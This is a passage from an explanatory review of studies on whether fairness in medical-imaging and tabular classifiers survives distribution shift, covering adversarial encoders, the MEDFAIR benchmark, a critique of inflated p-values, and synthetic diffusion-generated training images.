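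On Boston's own test images, models trained the ordinary way missed disease up to 30 percentage points more often in some age groups than in others. Logistic regression probes could predict every attribute from the frozen representations, and models whose representations made the attributes easier to predict tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five published examples. Some of the fairness methods, including DANN, could close a 20-point age gap in missed cardiomegaly with little loss of AUC. As the theory predicts, "No Finding" models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences in calibration between groups.

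The five outside collections came from Stanford, Bethesda (two), Alicante and Hanoi. They differ from the Boston collection in many ways, including how often a collapsed lung appears. The rate is 3.4% in the Boston images, 0.3% in those from Alicante and 28.4% in one of the Bethesda collections. Statistical tests showed shifts in both base rates and images for most groups, so no guarantee held for either kind of invariance.

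Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between a model's gap in missed disease in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age to −0.50 for a collapsed lung by race and sex. It was weakly positive (below 0.5) in three combinations and negative in five, where models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

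These correlations use the outside collections merged into one, which makes the results for age and sex harder to interpret. For example, Alicante has the oldest patients, so a model that misses more disease there would show an age gap in the merged data even if it performed equally well for all ages within each hospital. The results for race are simpler to interpret because Stanford's is the only outside collection that records it.

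Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with only Boston's data should choose a model. They kept the models whose AUC was close to that of the best ordinary model and compared eight rules for choosing among them. They scored each rule by its excess, which is how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was in new hospitals than the smallest gap any available model achieved there. Choosing the model that leaked least about A gave a smaller average excess than choosing the model with the smallest gap on Boston's data. When they instead picked each training method's fairest model on Boston's data, DANN had the smallest average excess.

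DANN did better than CDANN, which is odd because class-conditional invariance is the kind that holds when base rates change. But the images had changed too, and the difference between the two adversaries may be due to chance. The scores are relative to the best available model, so we can't tell from them how large the remaining gaps were, or whether DANN narrowed them by missing more disease in the better-served group.

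### What the very small p-values measure

Yang and colleagues compared the methods in 42 settings, each a combination of outside collection, task and attribute. They reported a p-value of 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN's advantage over ordinary training, using a rank-sum test. This test ranks two sets of numbers together and calculates how often chance would place one set at least as far below the other. With 42 numbers per method, the most extreme result is that every number in one set lies below every number in the other. That would happen by chance about once in 1.7 × 10²⁴ attempts, so the smallest possible p-value is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, which is far larger than the published one.

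The test must therefore have compared something more numerous than the settings, almost certainly the 1,000 bootstrap resamples that Yang and colleagues drew for each method. A bootstrap resample is a random draw from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and the spread across resamples shows how much an average might vary from sample to sample. Drawing more resamples adds no patients and so no new evidence, yet with 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same difference between the methods would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

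Working backwards from the p-values gives a more useful figure, the share of resample pairs in which the favoured option had the smaller excess gap. If the options did not differ, this share would be 50%.

| Comparison | Published p-value | Share of resample pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DANN against ordinary training | 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | About 80% |
| Choosing the lowest probe accuracy against the smallest home gap | 9.60 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | About 76% |
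| Choosing the lowest probe AUC against the smallest home gap | 1.95 × 10⁻¹² | About 59% |

If the two sets of resamples are independent, 80% corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.2, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A test that compared the methods within each setting might give stronger or weaker evidence.

The settings also overlap. Stanford's collection provides 16 of the 42 settings, including every one that involves race. Model selection uses only Boston's data, so each training method contributes just 16 chosen models, and those for age and sex are each tested at four or five sites. DANN's advantage is therefore plausible but needs follow-up, since it comes from one training hospital and the evidence for it is much weaker than the p-values suggest.

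### Splitting an outside gap into parts

A gap can open in a new hospital because the model was already unfair, or because the move affects one group more than another. Yang and colleagues separate these with a simple identity. For any error rate,

outside gap = home gap + (change in group 1's rate) − (change in group 2's rate).

Their example reverses the main experiment. They trained an ordinary "No Finding" model on Stanford's images and tested it on Boston's. At Stanford it missed disease about equally often in women and men, with a difference of 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men. If the women's rate was the slightly higher one at Stanford, the outside gap is

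0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points,

which matches the published figure. (The paper gives the home gap as −0.1, apparently with the opposite sign convention.) Almost all of the gap therefore came from the unequal effect of the move, and no amount of extra fairness training at Stanford could have removed it by shrinking the home gap.

The identity does not explain why women fared worse. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) connect the change to the model's operating point, the balance between missed disease and false alarms at the chosen cut-off. That balance may depend partly on how they chose cut-offs. They set a separate cut-off for each dataset, choosing the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. "No Finding" applies to 10% of Stanford's images and 40% of Boston's,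 and the best F1 cut-off is usually more lenient when a label is more common. If they reset the cut-off in Boston, that alone would have led the model to call more ill patients healthy in both groups.

Differences in base rates explain only some of the gaps, even within Boston. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced the Boston test set so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race, some gaps in missed disease shrank but others remained large.

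They conclude that developers need to limit both the gap between groups on their original data and the unequal effects of a distribution shift, and that hospitals should keep checking a model's performance in each group after adopting it. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment. A developer could therefore truthfully report a small gap and still sell a model that would be unfair to the buyer's patients.

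### The MEDFAIR benchmark

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2023) compared 11 training methods by training more than 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images and brain scans. Three of the methods are adversarial: LAFTR, the class-conditional method of Zhao and colleagues, and Learning Not to Learn, which reduces the mutual information between the features and A. Two others try to separate sensitive information from the rest of the code.

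The researchers measured overall AUC, the lowest AUC of any group, and the gap between the highest and lowest group AUCs. They ranked the 11 methods on each measure for every combination of dataset and attribute, then tested whether the average ranks differed. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any measure, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data or from a different one. Some methods ranked above ordinary training on same-source data but below it on data from a different source.

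For the outside tests, Zong and colleagues used two pairs of collections, one of the Stanford and Boston chest X-rays and one of brain scans from machines with magnets of different strengths. The smaller brain-scan collection has fewer than 200 scans. The X-ray pair combines several kinds of shift. According to the appendix of *MEDFAIR*, about 90% of both white and non-white patients at Stanford have an abnormality, compared with 65% of white and 52% of non-white patients in Boston. A useful model that satisfied demographic parity at Stanford would probably fail it in Boston, even if abnormalities looked identical in both places.

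"No significant difference" is weak evidence here, because the test needs large differences in rank. For k methods and N settings, two average ranks must differ by at least

q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where q is about 3.22 for 11 methods at the 5% level. The home tests cover 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, so the ranks must differ by about 3.4 places. The outside tests cover at most 10, even if each pair is used in both directions, which raises the requirement to about 4.8 places. If ordinary training ranked in the middle, at sixth, a rival would need an average rank of about 1.2. It would have to come first almost every time. The benchmark can therefore rule out an adversary that wins nearly everywhere, but not one that helps moderately.

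SWAD, which does not use the sensitive attribute A, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. It averages a model's weights over many training steps to find a solution that small changes to the weights barely affect. But even SWAD was not significantly better than ordinary training, and Zong and colleagues observe that such methods can raise every group's AUC while widening the gap between groups.

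### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because Yang and colleagues' p-values overstate the evidence for a difference, while MEDFAIR's test has little power to detect one. The studies also measure different things.

An AUC gap can be zero while equality of opportunity fails completely. Suppose a model gives every ill patient in group 0 a score of 0.8 and every healthy one 0.4, while the scores in group 1 are 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks all ill patients above all healthy ones within each group, so both AUCs are 100%. But with a cut-off of 0.6, it detects every ill patient in group 0 and none in group 1. An adversary that aligned the two groups' scores would close this 100-point gap in true positive rates and leave the AUCs unchanged. Yang and colleagues' measure would show a large improvement, while MEDFAIR's main measures would show no change. The AUC gap tests only how well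 a model ranks patients within each group, although Zong and colleagues describe it as consistent with the condition behind equalized odds.

The way each team selected its models suggests the same conclusion. Every method has settings, such as the weight on the adversary, so each team had to choose which version to compare. Yang and colleagues chose the version with the smallest gap between groups in missed disease on data from the training source, as long as its AUC was acceptable. In MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues chose the version with the best AUC for the worst-served group. They searched adversary weights from 0.01 to 5, and because removing A often lowers AUC, their rule may have favoured weights too small to remove much of it. Even among ordinary models, which have no adversary, choosing by worst-group AUC instead of overall AUC significantly improved the worst-served group's results,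 with no significant loss overall.

Whether an adversary helps also depends on the kind of shift. Jones and colleagues introduced one bias at a time and found that an adversary helped noticeably only when the disease looked different in one group's training images. Data from real hospitals combine such differences with changes in base rates, labels and equipment, so the same adversary could help in one hospital and do harm in another. An average over many hospitals would then depend heavily on which ones the researchers included.

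It is also unclear whether removing A improved fairness. Yang and colleagues measured leakage only with logistic regression, so DANN may have removed A only partly and acted mainly as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. SWAD's results in MEDFAIR show that a method can transfer well without using A. But low leakage predicted fairness in new hospitals better than high accuracy on data from the original hospitals did, which suggests that information about A does matter. Training a second adversary on randomly shuffled group labels could help separate these explanations. If it improved fairness in new hospitals as much as the real adversary, the removal of A could not be the reason.

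### Across US states and years

Fairness also fails to transfer in settings other than hospitals. Ding and colleagues used the American Community Survey to build replacements for the Adult dataset, with five prediction tasks and data from every US state for 2014 to 2018. The income task includes about 1.66 million people in 2018 alone.

The researchers trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, a standard and accurate choice for tabular data, on one state's data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested it in the other 49 states. Both its accuracy and its parity gap between racial groups varied widely and unpredictably from state to state. The same happened after they adjusted the model's output to satisfy demographic parity in the home state. Some variation is expected because incomes differ between states, and a change in base rates is usually enough to break parity.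 Results were similar for the other tasks and fairness criteria. None of these tests included an adversary or a learned representation, so they show how unstable fairness is across regions but not whether a fair encoder would do better.

Two other tests did include a learned representation, the prototype clustering of Zemel and colleagues. In the first, clustering reduced the parity gap by about 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others, even though each state had its own model. In the second, Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed almost constant with or without a fairness method, including when the method was clustering.

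Clustering had achieved little fairness to lose, so this stability is less reassuring than it sounds. The table gives national results on the income task, with the parity gap between white and Black people in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, one national model | Parity gap | Accuracy, one model per state | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
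| Clustering | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Adjusted output | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | 0.6 |

In the national model, clustering reduced accuracy by three points and the gap by one point. Adjusting the output almost eliminated the gap and reduced accuracy by less. Fitting a separate model for each state improved accuracy in every row, which is a practical reason to train on local data where there is enough of it. Ding and colleagues leave open why fairness was more stable over time than across states. Four years is also a short period, and a longer one might include larger changes in employment and pay.

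### From photographs to cartoons

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a fair VAE on a much more drastic shift in *Face4FairShifts*. Their dataset has 100,000 face images in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In the main fairness test, a model learns from three styles and then predicts whether each face in the fourth is elderly. A is gender in one version of the test and race (Black or non-Black) in the other. The published figures are averages over all four choices of the held-out style.

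Lin and colleagues compared FVAE, the fair VAE from *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement*, with five other methods, most of them designed for unfamiliar data. FVAE had the largest equalized-odds gap in both versions. With gender as A, its gap was 15.4 points, against 13.2 for the best method. With race as A, it was 17.7 points, against 14.5. These figures add the gaps in true and false positive rates, so the result for equality of opportunity alone could be better or worse. The differences are modest, and two other methods came within 0.2 points of FVAE on gender.

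FVAE was also the least accurate of the six with gender as A, at 74.6%. In a separate test on held-out styles, an ordinarily trained model predicted age with 88.0% accuracy. Lin and colleagues did not publish fairness gaps for ordinary training in either test, so it is unclear whether FVAE improved or worsened fairness.

They tested the older methods only on random splits, where the training and test images have the same mixture of styles, although their dataset could also have shown how much fairness those methods lose under a shift. With gender as A, the parity gaps on these splits were 9.2 points for prototype clustering, 8.3 for Zhang and colleagues' adversary and 7.1 for normalizing flows. No method appears in both the random-split and held-out-style fairness tests, so the larger gaps on held-out styles could come from the shift or from the choice of methods.

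Moving from photographs to cartoons is a severe test, and few organisations would use a model this way. The hospital studies are more realistic, but none of their models was a fair VAE. The closest was Orthogonal Disentangled Representations, a disentanglement method in MEDFAIR whose loss includes a KL term. The original VFAE and FFVAE experiments did not measure fairness under a shift either. The Fairness GAN seems to have no published test on a shifted population. The favourable results from new hospitals therefore concern adversarial encoders and do not apply to a generator, because new patients' images do not pass through it.

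## Synthetic training images and fairness under distribution shift

Generative models can also improve fairness by adding synthetic images of groups and conditions that are rare in the training data. This approach keeps the real images and their link to the group, whereas the Fairness GAN and its successors push the data towards parity, and adversarial encoders try to remove A. Several studies report smaller fairness gaps at hospitals that supplied none of the labelled training images, which adversarial encoders have not achieved reliably.

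### How the pipeline works

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on images with a known diagnosis, plus any unlabelled images. The model receives the diagnosis as an input, and sometimes also an attribute such as sex or hospital. For unlabelled images, zeros replace the diagnosis.
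2. Generate new images, keeping each diagnosis as common as before but making every group equally common.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images, choosing the proportions by performance on validation data.

Suppose a hospital has 900 images from group 0, 90 of them showing a disease, and 100 from group 1, only 4 of them showing it. Adding 1,000 synthetic images made this way would add 500 from each group, with 47 cases of the disease in each. Group 1 would then have 51 cases instead of 4. The link between group and disease would also weaken, because the disease rate would be 9.8% in group 0 and 8.5% in group 1, instead of 10% and 4%.

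### Results on three kinds of medical image

Ktena and colleagues tested the method on lymph node tissue, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The percentages below are relative changes from a baseline without synthetic images, and "shifted" means data from a different source. For the skin results, the team kept at most 100 training examples of the rarer sex.

| | Tissue | Chest X-rays | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
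| Labelled training images | Three hospitals | Stanford | Hawaii and California |
| Shifted test images | Another hospital | Bethesda | Australia |
| Synthetic share of training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Performance at home | Better | AUC slightly better | Detection of skin cancers up 27.3% |
| Performance on shifted data | Accuracy up 48.5% | AUC up 5.2% | Detection of skin cancers up 63.5% |
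| Fairness gap at home | Smaller between hospitals | Down 31.7% between races | No larger between sexes |
| Fairness gap on shifted data | Not measured | Down 44.6% between sexes | 7.5 times smaller between sexes |

The tissue result is weak evidence about fairness between patients, because the groups were the three training hospitals. The paper reports that the gap between these hospitals fell by 20 percentage points in its text, but by 30 in its summary table. Most of the gain in accuracy came from randomly changing the images' colours, a simpler technique. The best model combined these colour changes with synthetic images, and was only 3.2% more accurate than a model that used the colour changes alone.

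For X-rays, the AUC gap between the sexes fell by 3.1 points, which implies a fall from about 7 points to 4. This does test fairness at an outside hospital but, as with MEDFAIR, equal AUCs would not ensure equal true positive rates. The Bethesda collection has no data on race, so the improvement in the gap between races is known only for Stanford.

The skin experiment comes closest to testing equality of opportunity, because it compares true positive rates for melanoma and two other high-risk skin cancers. The published reductions imply that the gap between men and women in the Australian images fell from about 5 points to 0.7. However, the diffusion model had already trained on unlabelled Australian images, so the result does not show how the method would work in a place whose images the model had never seen. A hospital could also train the model on its own unlabelled photographs.

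### Why adding images can work where removal fails

A classifier trained on only four sick patients from a group has little data on how the disease looks in that group. Removing A from its representation adds no data and may discard useful features that happen to reveal the group. Extra synthetic images let the classifier learn how the disease looks in each group. They also do not require equal rates of positive predictions across groups, so the base-rate bound on accuracy does not apply.

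Balancing the groups can also distort risk estimates when a disease really is more common in one of them. In the example, a classifier that can recognise group 1 from an image would learn a base rate of 8.5% for that group, although the true rate is 4%, and would tend to overestimate the group's risk.

Training on synthetic images also doesn't guarantee fairness after a shift. In their theoretical argument, Ktena and colleagues assume that people with the same diagnosis and from the same group look the same in the training data as in the target population. A new type of camera can break this assumption, which class-conditional invariance also depends on.

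Scarcity cannot explain the X-ray result, because that generator received only the diagnosis and was not designed to balance the sexes. Ktena and colleagues suggest that synthetic images also act as regularisation. In the skin experiments, the synthetic images made the classifier's features more alike across countries. But similar features were not enough to produce fairness, since RandAugment, which randomly distorts real images, aligned the features even more closely and widened the gap between the sexes in the Australian test.

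### Demographically balanced chest X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, extended the idea with RoentGen-v2, a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from text. They trained it on about 68,000 X-rays from Boston, each paired with a prompt that gave the patient's age, race and sex followed by the radiologist's summary. They then reused each summary with every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups to generate 565,154 images in which each finding was about equally common across groups.

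The team compared four ways to train a classifier: on real images only, on synthetic images only, on a mixture, and on synthetic images first and then real ones. The last method, called synthetic pretraining, gave the highest AUC on test images from all five institutions, more than 137,000 X-rays in total. AUC rose from 77.2% to 79.8% in Boston and by 3 to 7 points elsewhere. Mixing real and synthetic images did not improve AUC in Boston or Hanoi.

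The fairness results compare the best-served and worst-served of eight groups. "Missed disease" is again the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. Gaps are in percentage points. The number before each arrow is the gap with real images only, and the number after it is the gap with synthetic pretraining.

| Test site | Groups | Gap in missed disease | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
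| Boston (home) | Sex and race | 26.0 → 21.0 | 14.9 → 14.9 |
| Boston (home) | Sex and age | 61.4 → 51.9 | 11.0 → 10.4 |
| Stanford | Sex and race | 12.3 → 9.9 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Stanford | Sex and age | 43.4 → 34.6 | 11.4 → 8.5 |
| Bethesda | Sex and age | 34.9 → 26.9 | 21.0 → 16.8 |
| Alicante | Sex and age | 60.3 → 49.0 | 29.5 → 31.5 |

Moroianu and colleagues report a 19.3% smaller gap in missed disease, which is the average of these six reductions. Two of the six come from the home hospital. The other four average about 20%, so fairness improved at least as much outside that hospital. The team did not measure fairness in Hanoi, where few records include age or sex.

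AUC rose in almost every group, so the gaps did not narrow by making the models worse at ranking patients in the better-served groups. But the remaining gaps are very large. In Alicante, the rate of missed disease still differed by 49 points between the best-served and worst-served groups. The 95% confidence intervals before and after pretraining are clearly separate only for the age comparisons at Stanford and Alicante.

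Classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest gaps in missed disease between groups defined by sex and age. Finishing the training with real images improved AUC but apparently restored some of the unfairness in the Boston data. The experiments did not include an equally large synthetic dataset with Boston's original mix of patients, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from balance and how much from having eight times as many images.

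*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) reports a smaller test using a deliberately biased training set from Stanford. Its synthetic X-rays made fluid around the lungs equally common in both sexes. On images from Boston, the classifier performed better and the fairness gap between the sexes shrank slightly.

Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report much smaller fairness gaps, but they did not test at a new hospital. They generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each disease label, and gave demographic details for only about a tenth of them. All three real collections they tested on also supplied training images, and they do not name the test site in their fairness tables.

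Their main fairness comparison also varies the kind of model along with the training data. The two models trained with synthetic images had racial gaps in AUC of 1.3 and 1.4 points, while the others had gaps of 1.8 to 7.1 points. A supplementary test provides better evidence because it keeps the model the same. As the synthetic share of the training data rises from 0% to 100%, the racial gap falls from 6.2 points to 1.0. Rehman and colleagues also report gaps in true positive rates of at most 2.4 points after synthetic training, but give no corresponding figures for training on real images alone.

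### When the generator serves some groups worse

A generator can pass on the unfairness it is supposed to correct. *Are generative models fair?* (2025) tested this by training a VAE on photographs of skin conditions. Each training set had 1,668 images, either all of light skin, all of dark skin, or half of each. The researchers measured how accurately the VAE reconstructed 500 new images of light skin and 500 of dark skin, and repeated the experiment ten times.

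More training images of a group improved the VAE's reconstructions of that group, but it still reconstructed dark skin less accurately than light skin when half of its training images showed dark skin. Even a model trained only on dark skin did slightly worse on dark skin than a model trained only on light skin did on light skin.

The cause of the difference in reconstruction quality is unclear. Some specific conditions were more common in one group, and diffuse rashes may be harder to reconstruct than sharply outlined lesions. The VAE's uncertainty, measured by the spread of its codes, was about the same for both groups, so it could not be used to detect the difference.

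If a generator blurs or omits signs of disease on dark skin, its images may teach a classifier to miss those signs. The VAE study did not train a classifier, so it does not show how much harm such images would do. It also used far fewer images than the diffusion studies, and a newer generator may do better. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not rule it out. Dermatologists judged only half of a sample of their synthetic skin images good enough for a diagnosis, and the published averages do not separate skin tones. The outside skin collections also lacked skin-tone labels.

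RoentGen-v2 also had more trouble generating images of Asian patients, a rare group. Its developers discarded a prompt if repeated attempts failed to produce an image whose apparent age, race and sex all matched it. Almost all the discarded prompts failed on race, and the final dataset has about 98,000 images of Asian patients, compared with about 156,000 for each of the other groups.

This check may introduce bias because, like the AC-GAN, it favours images that a classifier can easily assign to a group. Even before the check, classifiers identified race correctly in 98% of RoentGen-v2's images and 95% of real ones, which suggests that the generator exaggerates differences between the groups.

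### Resampling and real data

Resampling a dataset to balance it takes much less computation than generating images. It repeats real examples from small groups, or gives them more weight, until each group counts equally. In Ktena and colleagues' skin experiments, resampling slightly reduced the gap between the sexes, while synthetic images did much better on the Australian data. However, the synthetic images had an advantage because only the generator had access to unlabelled Australian photographs. Neither Ktena and colleagues nor Moroianu and colleagues tested resampling on X-rays.

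*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of synthetic images on fairness depends on how rare the smallest group is. The researchers trained classifiers to predict blond hair in CelebA and measured accuracy on the combination of sex and hair colour where the classifier performed worst. They compared this approach with Group-DRO, which uses no synthetic images and instead gives more weight to the group on which the classifier performs worst.

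| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, original data | Worst-group accuracy, 99.9% of images fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8% | 31.7% |
| Group-DRO | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| Best synthetic images | 84.1% | 81.8% |

Reweighting was enough when there were more than 1,000 images of the rarest combination, blond men. When there were almost none, there was little to reweight, but a generator already trained on other pictures could still produce images of blond men. The test faces came from the same collection as the training faces, so the results show what happens when a misleading association disappears, but not how a model performs at a new site.

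The evidence from hospital records is less encouraging. In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) predicted deaths among patients admitted with heart failure. They trained classifiers on records from Boston or from Stanford in 2016–2019 and tested them on Stanford patients from 2021–2024. They compared two kinds of resampling with two ways of generating synthetic records: a GAN for tabular data, and SMOTE, which blends the features of similar patients.

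No method consistently improved AUC within racial and ethnic groups. The GAN raised the true positive rate for some groups by 4 to 13 points in some Stanford-trained models, but only with a cut-off of 50%; the gain disappeared when cut-offs were chosen for accuracy. In simulations where features predicted the outcome differently in each group, both kinds of resampling and SMOTE helped the smaller group more than the GAN did. Kumar and Rose advise considering the simple methods first, though they note that results may differ for images.

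Synthetic images can reduce the number of real labelled images a classifier needs. With synthetic pretraining, a classifier trained on fewer than 10,000 real X-rays matched or exceeded the AUC of one trained on all 66,000 without it. In the tissue experiments, one to ten labelled images from each of two hospitals were enough to match the performance that otherwise required 1,000. But that generator also used 1.8 million unlabelled images from the training hospitals, so the method reduced labelling work but still needed many images.

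Adding synthetic images can also make a classifier worse when the real dataset is very small. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 balanced synthetic scan slices to real datasets of different sizes. With 40,000 real slices, the classifier did better than one trained on a balanced subset of real data, both on average and for its worst-served group. With only 500, the synthetic slices made the classifier worse, because their differences from real scans outweighed what it could learn from the real ones.

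None of these experiments compares synthetic images with the same number of newly collected images from the under-represented group. New patients can show variations of a disease that are absent from the generator's training data. Kumar and Rose's Boston data, for example, contain only 45 hospitalisations of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients out of 43,663. A generator can produce thousands of variations on those records, but the records provide little information about what new patients from that group will look like.
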